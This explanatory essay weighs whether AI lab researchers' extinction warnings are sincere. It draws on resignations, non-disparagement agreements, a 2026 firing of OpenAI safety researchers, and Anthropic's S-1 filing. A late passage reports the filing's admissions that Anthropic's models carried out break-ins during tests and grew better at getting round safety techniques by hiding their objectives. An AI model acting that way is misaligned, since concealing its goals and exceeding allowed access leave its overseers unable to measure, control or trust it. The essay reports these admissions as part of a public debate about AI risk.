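Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic before any of his equity vested. Employees have to stay six months for that, and he had been there four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars.

The timing of his resignation makes it good evidence that he is sincere. Someone who wanted both the money and the attention could have waited two months until November, collected his first shares and then resigned with the same speech. A marketer probably would have, given how much the shares were worth. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably kept their shares.

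Some facts weaken the case that Coxon is sincere. He still has equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he gains if frightening people raises the value of every frontier lab. He is 27 and has worked at two of the most sought-after employers in the world, so he can earn a great deal elsewhere. He also became famous in a day, which some people would want.

The OpenAI shares are the weakest of these reasons for doubt. He accused OpenAI by name of gambling with people's lives and said that many of its staff hadn't taken in what was at stake. Those accusations are unlikely to support the share price, and his shares would probably lose value if governments acted on his warning. Selling them or giving them away would have made him only slightly more credible. His fame is a better reason for doubt, though according to Lambert he had no idea how famous he would become.

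### Why don't they quit?

Newport was appalled that people could say they might kill everybody and then go back to work. Many critics argue that if these people believed their own warnings, they would quit.

The strength of the argument depends on how many believers would quit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 99% of lab staff who don't believe the warnings stay in their jobs. If only 20% of believers would stay, staying is strong evidence against belief, and an outsider who began 50% confident that a staff member believes the warnings should drop to 17%. If 85% of believers would stay, she should drop only to 46%.

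One reason to think that most would stay in their jobs is self-interest. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills her would lose her salary by resigning and still face nearly the same risk, because her employer would replace her within weeks.

An unselfish researcher has a harder calculation. If her work changes the risk of extinction by one in a million, it changes the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people now alive by 8,000, far more than most people can hope to prevent in any other career. But her work could either raise the risk or lower it. Someone on Hubinger's team, whose job is to make AI safer, can reasonably believe that staying lowers it. Someone who makes models more capable needs a more elaborate justification, usually Amodei's argument that a careful company should be at the front. Samin writes that dozens of people do such work at Anthropic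 who would refuse to do it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and he thinks they are wrong to believe that they help. Their choice of employer suggests that they care about the danger, although their reasoning also justifies keeping one of the best-paid jobs in the world.

According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Marks named commercial pressure as one reason the companies keep pushing ahead. People often keep doing what they think is dangerous when everyone around them does it and the pay is good.

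Some staff who believe the warnings have quit, including Coxon and Kokotajlo. The objection that sincere believers would quit has most force against someone who works on capabilities, puts the risk at 50% or more, and can't explain how the work helps. It has very little force against a safety researcher who puts the risk at 10%.

### The price of speaking

Outsiders hear only from staff who are free to talk. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement never to criticise it. He refused, although Alexander reports that refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI dropped these terms after reporters exposed them that May, but the loss he expected when he refused is still what matters for judging his sincerity.

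Before May 2024, a former OpenAI employee who said nothing about safety might have been unworried, or might have signed one of the agreements. Their silence was therefore poor evidence that they had no complaints.

A second dispute began on 1 October 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, including the Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano had joined in September. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) includes both sides' accounts.

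OpenAI says that an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what they had shared. OpenAI also sent its staff a memo, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that "talking to METR" was his job and that nobody gave him further details. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

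Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right, because the answer depends on what the three researchers sent and to whom. A company can have honest reasons for keeping secrets even from an inspector, but it can also use secrecy rules to get rid of people who embarrass it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes a further complaint from the letter, that former colleagues are now "afraid to speak". That could be true even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who sees three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator, and doesn't know what broke the rules, will avoid even contact that is allowed.

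Silence from OpenAI's staff is now weaker evidence that they aren't worried, and a warning from one of them is stronger evidence that the person is worried. Anthropic's staff spoke more freely in September, and the company did not retract Hubinger's estimate, so their posts carried less risk. Hubinger risked some anger from colleagues who were waiting for the share sale, but he took a much smaller risk than Kokotajlo did.

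### Extinction in a prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the American public. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

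Anthropic's SEC filing is limited evidence of what the company really thinks about extinction, even though investors can sue if it misstates or omits an important risk. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints the central sentence in full. It begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization", and goes on to mention outside researchers, regulators and others. The concern is that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers lack appropriate safeguards. The sentence gives no probability or date, and "existential" need not mean extinction.

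Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down the danger quite a lot. He is right about the grammar. Anthropic writes "We believe" when it says AI will transform every sector of the economy, but on human extinction it says only that concerns have been raised, without saying by whom. That sentence would be true whether Amodei put the risk at 25% or thought Hubinger's view was nonsense.

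The company is franker about things that have already happened. It discloses break-ins by its models during tests. Its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also admits that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop safety measures. These admissions are awkward for a company that sells itself as the careful one, and outsiders can check some of them.

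Anthropic's S-1 is close to a direct test of the theory that the warnings are marketing, because it was addressed to the investors they supposedly excite. It opened with cures for major diseases and faster economic growth, and left existential risk to the risk factors section. If Anthropic had thought that warning of existential risk would help sell shares, it would have put the warning nearer the front.

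The filing is much weaker evidence that the warnings are sincere. A cautious lawyer lists every risk that anyone might later accuse the company of hiding, however unlikely, so a sincere company and a cynical one would both have included the sentence. What Hubinger wrote may even have made it unavoidable. The State of AI pointed out before the filing that if Anthropic underplayed the danger, a serving research leader would be on record contradicting it. The disclosure therefore can't count as separate confirmation of what he wrote.

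Liability is also a poor check on claims about extinction in particular. Risk factors exist to warn investors that they may lose money, and shareholders can sue Anthropic if it misstates its revenue or hides a break-in. But nobody could sue it for understating the chance that AI kills everyone if that then happened.
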